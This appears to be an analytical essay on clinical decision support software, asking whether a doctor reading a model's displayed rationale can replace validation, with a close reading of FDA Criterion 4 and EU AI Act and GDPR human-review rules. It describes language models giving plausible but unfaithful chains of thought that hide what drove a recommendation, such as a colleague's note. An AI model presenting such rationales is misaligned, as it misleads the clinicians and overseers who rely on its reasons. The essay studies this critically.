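# When showing a model's reasoning is treated as a substitute for validating it

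## The safeguard and the four assumptions behind it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Some products do little more than warn of drug interactions. Others recommend a course of action for a particular patient, and when these rely on machine learning, nobody wrote the rule that turns the patient's record into advice. Regulators and hospitals need some basis for letting doctors use such products. One is evidence that the advice is usually right. Another, which some laws and oversight schemes accept, is that the doctor can see and judge the reasons for the advice.

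A patient arrives with a fever and a cough. Software reviews the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, recommends one specific antibiotic, and shows its reasons to a doctor, who decides what to prescribe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, describes almost exactly this product in its guidance for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product otherwise meets the terms of a statutory exemption. One of those terms is that the doctor can "independently review" the basis for the recommendation. The example is realistic. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language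 model's choices with those of hospital doctors, and *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a system for hospital patients with pneumonia.

### Two grounds for trust

Validation means measuring how often a system is right, and for whom, on representative cases that its developers did not use to build it. For the antibiotic software, an evaluator might collect the records of a thousand past patients whose laboratory cultures eventually identified the bacterium, run the software on what the doctors knew at the time, and count how often the recommended drug would have worked. If it would have failed in sixty patients, the evaluator can then check whether those failures cluster, for example among nursing-home residents or in one hospital where resistance is common. The evaluator never needs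 to know why the software chose a particular drug.

Doctors already trust most medicines because other experts have vetted them. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), point out that many physicians know little about the trial behind a drug they prescribe. They have reason enough to trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts scrutinise and use it. Antonie and colleagues similarly call for antibiotic software to undergo structured offline testing, away from patient care, before anyone considers using it clinically.

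Even if a doctor knows that the software fails in six cases out of a hundred, she can't tell from that whether today's patient is one of the six. Inspection is meant to help her find out. She reads the software's reasons and judges whether they support this drug for this patient, much as a senior physician listens for the weak step when a junior one presents a case. Inspection would appeal to a legislator because it requires no data set or trial and happens while someone can still stop the prescription.

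Validation measures how often a system is right across a population, so a system with an excellent rate may still be wrong today. Inspection assesses only one case and, even when that case is convincing, provides very little evidence about the next thousand.

### What the doctor sees, and what produced it

A displayed rationale is whatever a product shows the user as the reason for a recommendation. In the antibiotic product, it could be a set of citations to treatment guidelines, a short summary, or a list of the entries in the patient's record that counted most. If the product runs on a language model, the rationale may well be a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that the model writes before or along with its answer. For the patient with the cough, it might read: "Fever and cough suggest bacterial pneumonia. A hospital stay last month raises the chance of resistant bacteria. The patient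 recently took amoxicillin, so a drug from another class is preferable. The recommendation is therefore levofloxacin."

Some rationales are post-hoc explanations, generated after the answer has been settled. Babic and colleagues describe a common way of making one. Developers train a second, simpler model to imitate the outputs of the opaque one, then show users the simpler model's account while the opaque model still makes the decisions. They write that the reasons users see are "not necessarily the actual reasons" and call what users gain from them "ersatz understanding". They contrast this with interpretable models, where users read the same function that produces the output, such as a scoring table that adds points for age, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Much of the concern discussed below does not apply to interpretable models.

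The rest of the argument depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions: a rationale is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the answer. The levofloxacin rationale is plausible if a competent doctor would find it convincing, but it is faithful only if the hospital stay and the amoxicillin actually made the software more likely to recommend levofloxacin.

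*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into parts that apply readily to the ward. Each stated step should make a difference to the answer. If the model still recommends levofloxacin when "a hospital stay last month" is replaced with "no recent hospital stay", that step made no difference. The answer should depend on the stated steps and not on something else, and the text should disclose every factor that was critical to the answer. The steps should also be sound medicine, although the paper is less strict about this requirement because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The paper does not require the text to record every internal computation, which no readable text could do.

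Now suppose a colleague who saw the patient earlier wrote "levofloxacin?" in the notes. The software processes the notes with the rest of the record and recommends levofloxacin because of that name. The doctor sees the same rationale as before, which cites the fever, the cough, the hospital stay and the amoxicillin. The rationale is plausible, and every statement in it is true of the patient, but it is unfaithful to how the software chose the drug. If the colleague had written "doxycycline?", the software would have recommended doxycycline with an equally tidy rationale, while deleting the cough from the record would have changed nothing.

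*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "content steering" for cases in which a clinician's suggestion reappears in a model's output as though it came from independent analysis. The doctor believes that the software has independently reached the same opinion as her colleague, when it has only repeated the colleague's opinion. Closer reading will not reveal this, but a comparison like the one in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) can. The researchers keep the patient's case fixed, vary only the clinician's opinion attached to it, and see whether the model's answer changes.

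An unfaithful rationale can accompany a correct answer, and the colleague may have been right about levofloxacin. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from accuracy because a model can reach a correct answer through spurious reasoning or give a persuasive rationale for a wrong one. An unfaithful rationale leaves the doctor unable to tell these situations apart. A faithful one would have read "recommended because the notes mention it". That is a very poor argument for a drug, but it would have served her far better because she would have known how little the recommendation added.

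Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises the same concern about public benefits, where a system might deny a claim and explain the denial by citing factors that did not determine it.

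Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and FDA divides its effects into errors of commission and errors of omission. The doctor commits an error of commission if she prescribes levofloxacin because the software recommended it, despite a good reason against it in the patient's chart. She commits an error of omission if she fails to reduce the dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing because the software didn't mention it. Experiments are needed to determine whether displaying the software's reasons counteracts these errors or makes its suggestions harder to resist.

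### Four assumptions

Suppose that levofloxacin is the wrong drug. For the doctor to catch the error by inspecting the reasons, all of the following must hold:

1. The text reflects what drove the answer.
2. A fault in what drove the answer is visible in the text.
3. The reviewer notices the fault.
4. The reviewer acts on it.

The doctor's inspection of the colleague's note fails because the argument she is examining had no part in the choice, and she cannot discover this by reading the note. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different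 aspects of faithfulness.

An error can go unseen even when the rationale is faithful. Suppose the hospital stay did drive the recommendation, as stated in the rationale, but the software learned its resistance patterns from hospitals in another region, where levofloxacin works better than it does here. The sentence "A hospital stay last month raises the chance of resistant bacteria" is true and gives a real reason for the recommendation. But the software misjudged how much the stay mattered, and nothing on the screen shows that. Missing information can also go unseen. If a severe reaction to levofloxacin is recorded only in a scanned letter that the software never processed, the rationale won't mention it and will read as if the patient had never had a reaction.

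Even when the fault is visible, someone has to notice it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong, and prior beliefs, experience and the perceived consequences of a mistake influence how the overseer interprets them. A doctor who was already leaning towards levofloxacin will probably read the rationale with less suspicion than one who was not. Doctors who are well placed to find the weak step, such as infectious-disease specialists, also have the least use for the advice.

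A person who notices a problem may still not act on it. The same framework separates monitoring from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or change an output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise lists causal power and self-control as conditions of effective oversight, in addition to access to the relevant knowledge. The doctor may find the reasoning weak and prescribe levofloxacin anyway, because the ward is full or because only departing from the recommendation requires a written justification.

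Inspection catches an error only if all four assumptions hold. If *p*₁ is the share of wrong recommendations in which the text reflects what drove the answer, *p*₂ is the share of those in which the fault is visible, and so on, then the share of errors that inspection catches is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄. If each were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 0.41. The doctor would stop about twenty-five of the sixty wrong recommendations in the imagined thousand and prescribe the other thirty-five. This calculation leaves out the good recommendations that she rejects because their reasons happened to look weak.

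A rationale can help a doctor even if it doesn't describe how the software works, because she can use it as a list of things to look up. If it mentions amoxicillin, she can open the chart, find that the drug was something else, and reconsider. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) judges an explanation's usefulness by whether it helps a person verify the proposed answer. This is a real benefit, but it works best where the answer is easy to check, and much of the checking consists of the doctor working up the case herself.

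Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. So an unfaithful rationale can help people sort good advice from bad if it tends to look worse when the advice is worse. A doctor couldn't learn from one patient whether the antibiotic software has that property. Somebody would have to compare its rationales for good and bad advice across many cases with known answers.

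### Replacing validation or adding to it

The claim under test is that inspection can replace validation, and that nobody needs to establish beforehand how often the software is wrong because a doctor can read its reasons. A rule relies on this claim, whether or not its drafters would say so, to the extent that it waives evidence of performance because the reasons are visible. The claim requires all four assumptions to hold often enough to keep the errors that doctors miss at a tolerable level. But finding out whether they do means validating the doctor and the software together, by giving doctors right and wrong recommendations with their rationales and counting the errors they miss.

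A weaker claim, that inspection is useful alongside validation, is much easier to defend. It requires only that reading the rationale sometimes stops an error that would otherwise have reached the patient, without taking too much time or leading clinicians to reject too much good advice or place too much confidence in bad advice. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation on roughly these terms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept that it is no substitute for rigorous evaluation and call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. For instance, an explanation may reveal that a model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the clinician finds it worrying, which is a good reason to distrust the prediction for that patient. They also argue that validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control over the technology.

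Accuracy on test cases can also hide poor reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in multiple-choice exams but then misdiagnose a patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. Asking for reasons might expose the shortcut in a student, and might do so in software if the reasons it displays are the ones it used. But the paper recommends treating a model's explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning". Barez and colleagues similarly would keep chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but would not count it as sufficient explanation without further verification.

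Both claims can sound like the statement that doctors should be able to see the reasons, which few people would object to. But they lead to different conclusions about the antibiotic software when nobody has measured its error rate. The stronger claim implies that the software is ready for use on the ward, while the weaker one treats the rationale as a welcome extra on a product that still lacks its main evidence.

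## How US law exempts software whose basis a clinician can review

US medical device law covers software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016 Congress narrowed that coverage with the 21st Century Cures Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists five kinds of software that the Act removed from the legal definition of a device. Four are fairly remote from medical judgment: software for hospital administration, healthy living, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying data. The fifth is clinical decision support software, which is exempt under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act only if it meets four criteria.

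### The four criteria

Each criterion concerns the purpose for which the developer intends the software. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The software must not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It must display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline.
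3. It must support a health care professional, or offer that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort products by the data they use. The FDA treats a radiologist's written report as medical information but the scan as an image, so software that analyses the scan remains a device. It treats one blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Criterion 3 limits the exemption to software that advises professionals, so software for patients and carers stays under the device rules. Only criterion 4 concerns whether the professional can review the basis for the software's advice.

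Software that meets all four criteria is not a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review its safety or effectiveness before sale, and the developer doesn't have to show the agency how often it is wrong. Software that fails even one criterion remains a device, but it may not need a trial or even a review. Some devices need FDA approval before sale, others need only a notification to the agency, and others are exempt from premarket review. The decision support exemption goes further by removing the software from the device rules altogether.

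The exemption doesn't cover software that meets the statutory test for the highest-risk class of devices, or certain software for making and transfusing blood products. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring a software function back under the device rules by finding, after notice and public comment, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That finding requires evidence of the danger, and if nobody validated the software before sale, the evidence will probably have to come from its use on patients.

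### The case for trusting the clinician

As the bill headed to the Senate, the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson defended the exemption in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*. He thought it common sense that software merely supports a physician who has all the underlying information and can check the basis for a recommendation. The hospital federation FAH (2020) later described the exemption as a way to prevent over-regulation of fast-changing technologies that could transform patient care.

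Doctors have long consulted textbooks and practice guidelines that no device regulator approved, and society has trusted them to use these sensibly. Software that finds the relevant page of a guideline works like a good index. Putting every such product through device review would take developers time and money, and patients would bear some of the burden. A drug-interaction checker, for example, is only useful if it is current, and the FDA advises developers to keep such information up to date and link to its source. If review slowed the updates, doctors might work from older warnings or from memory.

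Thompson's argument depends on the physician having all the underlying information. For a drug-interaction warning, that may be a paragraph in the drug's official labelling, which takes a minute to read. For a model trained on a million patient records, it would include the records and the patterns the model learned from them, which no doctor could check between patients. The exemption can still apply to such a model, so the FDA has had to decide how much information is enough.

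### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

The agency's current answer is in its guidance of 29 January 2026, which the FDA still listed as final on its website in September 2026. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may take another approach if that approach also enables independent review. To satisfy Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that a developer disclose:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
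- the medical information it needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that the doctor can see, for example, which groups of patients the studies left out;
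- relevant information about the particular patient, including unknowns such as missing or corrupted data.

Only the patient's own information has to appear in the software's output. The rest, including the validation results, can go in the labelling, which a doctor may have read months before she sees a recommendation on the screen, or may never have opened.

Even so, the FDA's version of Criterion 4 covers more than showing reasons, because it treats validation as part of the basis for a recommendation. If the developer of the antibiotic software follows the advice, the doctor can learn that the software failed in sixty of a thousand test patients and that many of the sixty lived in nursing homes. But the developer describes these results to the doctor and doesn't submit them to the FDA. The doctor has to judge from the developer's summary whether the study patients resemble hers, and whether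 the developer kept the validation data separate from the data used to build the algorithm. Even an expert reviewer with access to the data might find those questions hard.

The FDA sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software, so a developer could report a mediocre result and still follow the recommendation. The agency also doesn't explain what happens if there are no results to report. One of its examples is a tool that uses a lung patient's daily step count to suggest follow-up options. In that example, the developer describes "any validation studies, as appropriate".

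Criterion 4 also depends on whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, so the developer has to design and label it for that purpose. The criterion doesn't require evidence that doctors who use the product do review the basis, or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA comes closest to asking for such evidence in one sentence, where it tells developers that "in some cases" they may need usability testing to find out whether their implementation meets the criterion. It doesn't specify the cases, what the test should measure or what result would be good enough. A usability test could show that doctors find and understand the information, but it couldn't show that they notice faults unless it included wrong recommendations.

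A product can have performance data and still fail Criterion 4. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports summary performance. The FDA classes it as a device because the doctor can't tell which parts of the patient's record it uses, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another of the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, fails because the doctor can't obtain the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

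Neither verdict depends on how often the tool is right. If the developers supplied the missing information, both tools would presumably be exempt from the device rules, even with the same algorithms and error rates. The FDA's demands are sensible, and a doctor would be better off with the information, but a developer could meet them in full by writing better documentation.

### From the first draft to the 2026 guidance

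The FDA's first draft of the guidance, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), proposed a much stricter test. A doctor would have to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software, and the recommendation's sources would have to be public, such as published studies or practice guidelines. Software that matched patients to a guideline could pass, but a model trained on one company's private records would have had difficulty passing, however well the company explained it.

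Health Data Management's *FDA extends regulatory reach to low-risk CDS software* objected that the statute requires only that the user be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and called the FDA's test much more restrictive. That is a fair reading of the statute, since following an argument is usually easier than coming up with it. But the stricter test had one advantage, because a doctor who reaches levofloxacin from the chart and the guideline has a reason to prescribe it that doesn't depend on the software's explanation.

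The FDA dropped both requirements in its second draft, in September 2019. This draft asked for a plain-language description of the "logic or rationale" behind a recommendation and allowed the developer to supply the supporting sources. One of its examples is a machine-learning algorithm that helps doctors distinguish influenza from other illnesses, but whose developer explains neither its logic nor its inputs. The FDA would have focused its oversight on this product because influenza can be serious. A note adds that if the logic and inputs were explained and available, so that the doctor could evaluate the basis for the software's recommendations, the same software would not be a device and would therefore fall outside the FDA's device oversight.

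Under the FDA's 2019 draft, software that explained its recommendations to health professionals did not count as a device, even if the patient's condition was critical, a category that includes conditions in which an accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid death. Severity mattered only for software that did not explain its recommendations. The FDA proposed not to enforce the device rules against low-risk products of this kind, such as an algorithm that alerts doctors to possible cholesterol problems.

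FDA officials Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) report in *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* that the 2019 draft drew 67 comments, and that some commenters asked how to explain a machine-learning product well enough for it to qualify. In the final guidance, issued in September 2022, the FDA asked developers to summarise the "logic or methods" and to describe the results of validation studies, which the draft had not asked for. It also dropped the proposed leniency towards low-risk products and read Criterion 3 far more narrowly. Software failed that criterion if it gave one specific recommendation, produced a risk score for a disease, or supported an urgent decision.

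Industry lawyers thought the FDA had rewritten the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that Criterion 3 requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and that a single recommendation is enough. Al-Faruque's *Legal expert* (2022) reported criticism of the guidance as a "disaster" for industry. Under the FDA's narrow reading, a developer whose software found only one suitable drug for a patient could either accept device status or pad the list with less suitable drugs.

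The FDA still reads Criterion 3 as excluding software that gives one specific output, but since January 2026 it has exercised enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements against it. Besides the antibiotic software, the agency's examples include software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant and software that sends patients with chronic back pain either to a surgeon or to conservative treatment. In practice, these products get much the same freedom as exempt ones, although the FDA could withdraw it without Congress.

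The FDA also asks for less explanation in its 2026 guidance. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and says this summary "could include, for example, the logic or methods". It advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first, which is good advice for a busy ward but leaves the developer to choose what the doctor sees first.

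### Urgency and automation bias

The FDA thinks doctors might fail to review a recommendation properly because of automation bias. In 2022 it said this bias is worse when doctors receive a single answer instead of a list, because they are more likely to accept it without considering other information. It said urgency also makes the bias worse, because doctors have no time to consider other information. The agency used both points to justify its narrow reading of Criterion 3.

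The FDA removed the point about single answers from its guidance in January 2026, when it began to exercise discretion for software that gives them. The agency cites no new evidence that a single answer is safer than it had thought. It still lists the "level of software automation" as a consideration under Criterion 4, but no longer explains how to recognize a high level or why it would matter. It does explain urgency, for which its only cited source is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support systems.

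Faruq and Deoras explain that the FDA no longer treats time-critical use as a reason to fail Criterion 3, but still considers it when deciding under Criterion 4 whether a doctor can review the basis for the software's advice. Urgency fits better under Criterion 4, because urgent advice is still advice, but nobody has time to check it. The change frees very few urgent products from device regulation. Software that predicts a patient's cardiovascular risk can benefit from enforcement discretion, but the same software fails Criterion 4 if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also remains a device.

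The FDA treats independent review as the remedy for automation bias, and lack of time as the main obstacle to that review. It doesn't consider whether a fluent rationale might make even an unhurried doctor more trusting, in which case more time would not be enough.

### The antibiotic software under the criteria

Suppose first that the antibiotic software matches patients to a published guideline. It takes the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics from the record, finds the matching row in the guideline, and displays the drugs listed there. It meets Criterion 1 because it analyses no images or signals, and Criterion 2 because the record and the guideline are medical information. It meets Criterion 3 because it gives the doctor a list of options to choose from. The FDA's examples include software that lists guideline-based options for adults with symptoms of pneumonia.

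The closest model for Criterion 4 is the FDA's example of software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease from practice guidelines. It identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's information matches their criteria, and shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. The antibiotic software could do the same: "The guideline lists these two drugs for patients with a hospital stay in the past 90 days. Hospital stay: 12 March. Allergy record: not found." The doctor can open the guideline and check the relevant row. She may know that the March entry was a clinic visit, not a hospital stay, and she can see that she needs to ask the patient about allergies.

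The exemption works best in a case like this. The rationale is faithful because it gives the matching rule that produced the list, and a mismatch shows up on the screen. Other experts have already examined the guideline. The clinician could still miss some errors, for example if the software regularly misreads dates in one hospital's records. But the remaining risk is close to that of using the printed guideline, which doctors already do.

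If the guideline lists only one drug for this patient, the software gives a single output and fails Criterion 3. The FDA then relies on enforcement discretion, but it doesn't explain who decides that only one option is clinically appropriate, or on what evidence. In this case, the developer can at least cite the guideline as authority for that claim.

If a language model replaces the matching rule, it processes the same record, recommends levofloxacin and writes its own rationale. It still analyses no images or signals. It is less certain to meet Criterion 2. The FDA expects general medical information to come from sources that others have verified, and Faruq and Deoras mark a product as failing Criterion 2 if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A language model may have learned about levofloxacin from textbooks, internet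 forums or both. The FDA doesn't explain whether training text counts as information that the software uses.

Criterion 3 again depends on enforcement discretion, and this time the claim that only levofloxacin is appropriate may be supported only by the model. If levofloxacin is the wrong drug, the claim is false. Only by validating the model could the developer learn how often that happens, and it would need to know this to say with any confidence that the product belongs in the category.

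Under Criterion 4, the developer can easily state the purpose and the users. It can list "the patient's record" as the input, although that would include the colleague's note with "levofloxacin?" in it. It can describe the general approach as a large language model, since the FDA's list of approaches includes "AI/ML techniques". Describing the data is harder if the developer bought access to a model that another company trained. Any results from clinical studies would be the most useful disclosure.

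The remaining item is the information about the particular patient, which the FDA says helps a doctor to understand clearly "how the logic was applied for the patient". The language model's rationale appears to show this, because it goes through the patient's details in order and arrives at a drug. On the screen, it could pass for the output of the guideline software. But the software's matching rule produced its list, while the language model's sentences may have had little to do with its choice.

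Whether a rationale satisfies Criterion 4 depends largely on whether "basis" means what produced the recommendation or what supports it. If it means what supports the recommendation, a rationale with accurate facts and sound citations may be enough even if the model chose levofloxacin because of the colleague's note, since the doctor can check the facts and citations herself. But the same rationale conceals the basis if the word means what produced the recommendation. The FDA's objection to the mammogram tool supports this stricter reading, because the agency asked for the key variables that "influenced the recommendations", and the note was one of them in this case. However, the agency doesn't define "basis" or ask developers to test whether a displayed rationale is faithful, and the guidance doesn't mention language models or generative AI.

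So a developer could honestly but wrongly believe that its product meets Criterion 4, because the rationale seems to explain the recommendation and doctors find it clear. Because exempt software falls outside the device rules, the developer can make this judgment itself, without FDA review.

The comparison with reference works is also weaker for language models. A guideline is the same for every reader, and specialists have debated it, so a doctor who trusts it is relying on the scrutiny of many others. A language model writes a new rationale for each patient, and that patient's doctor may be the first and only person to read it.

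Criteria that depend on intended purpose are also hard to apply to language models. A guideline matcher can only do what its developer built it to do, but a language model will respond to almost any question. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman et al., 2025) examined whether two popular models would provide the kind of decision support that the FDA regards as a device function, and found that they readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios. A developer may intend its product to offer lists of options to unhurried specialists, but a junior doctor may ask it about a collapsing patient and get one specific instruction.

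Barzilay, Corso and Kim, in a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, discuss tools already in use without FDA review. Such a tool may meet all four criteria for exemption, or it may be a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. It may also be a device whose developer misjudged Criterion 4, and the doctor using it could not tell this from the screen.

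## Other rules that rely on a person inspecting the reasons

Criterion 4 can exempt software from the US device rules partly because a doctor can review the basis for its advice. Lawmakers and regulators elsewhere also rely on human reviewers, but many also want evidence that the software works. The European Union allows human review to exempt software from its stricter rules in two fairly limited situations.

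### When human review lifts stricter rules

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in areas such as education, hiring, public benefits and policing. Article 6(3) allows a provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) to take a listed system back out of the class. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must meet at least one of these conditions:

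- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review";
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, which means processing their personal data automatically in order to evaluate them, stays in the high-risk class regardless.

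The condition about past decisions comes closest to the American exemption. Suppose a teacher has marked thirty essays, and software flags one because she usually gives similar work a higher mark. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require her review to be "meaningful and comprehensive". She must weigh the flag alongside whatever she considered when she first marked the essay, and the software must give her information about the discrepancy so that she can.

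The provider of this software is exempt from the Act's testing duties partly because a person will look at the flag and the reasons for it. If the software is bad at judging which essays are similar, the pupil depends on the teacher to notice, and the provider need not have measured how often the flags are wrong. The teacher had at least chosen a mark before she saw the flag, whereas a doctor who sees "levofloxacin" on the screen may not have chosen a drug yet, so the risk of automation bias is greater.

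The European Commission reads the exemption narrowly. It reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't escape the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A tool that finds the relevant legal provisions for an official handling a benefits claim may count as preparatory, but one that recommends refusing the claim doesn't, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation to play a decisive role in the decision. The FDA's approach is nearly the reverse, since a specific recommendation can go unregulated if a professional can review its basis.

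Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their assessment, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that providers no longer have to include a summary of the grounds for the exemption in the database entry. The public can still look up which condition a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought the system met it.

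The guidelines could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which cover the general principles, state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing them, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

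Human review also matters under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't apply if a person makes the decision. A firm can still fully automate a decision with such effects if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards, which normally include human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

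Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the article by employing someone to approve whatever the computer proposes, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

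The Court considered what usually happened after a poor score, and the referring court had found that lenders refused in almost every case. That is a better test than asking whether a human was formally in charge, but to apply it, someone has to find out how often loan officers depart from the score. A low rate of departure is ambiguous, because the officers may be deferring to the score without thinking, or the score may be good and they may have little reason to disagree. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know how often the score is wrong, and Article 22 doesn't require anyone to measure that.

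In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to clarify that a firm may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal kept the word "solely", so the article would still apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

### When the rules require testing as well

The AI Act requires both human oversight and testing for high-risk systems. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Article 15 requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must also describe, where appropriate, how well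 the system performs for particular groups of people.

The provider of the tool that recommends whether to refuse a benefits claim might decide in advance that the tool should wrongly recommend refusing no more than two in a hundred eligible people. The provider would then test it on past claims with known outcomes and report the result to the benefits office, so the office would know something about the tool's errors before an official read her first recommendation.

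The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". The official's job is therefore to catch errors that remain after testing. The provider must design the system so that she can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable her to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act associates especially with systems that give people recommendations.

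Awareness is a modest goal, because a person can know about automation bias and still follow bad advice. A provider might try to satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning on the login screen. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. On a strict reading, the provider should therefore test how well people oversee the system, perhaps by giving benefits officials some wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. The Act doesn't describe such a test, and providers may well read it less strictly.

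The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

The testing duties have weak points too. Article 9 lets the provider choose the thresholds, and no independent body has to check the provider's work on Annex III systems outside biometrics. Technical standards were supposed to make the duties more concrete. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

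The EU cited the missing standards when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the Annex III list, it moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them, it set the date at 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time for itself. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the demands are about right could be just as unhappy with the delay, since no provider has to meet them until the new dates.

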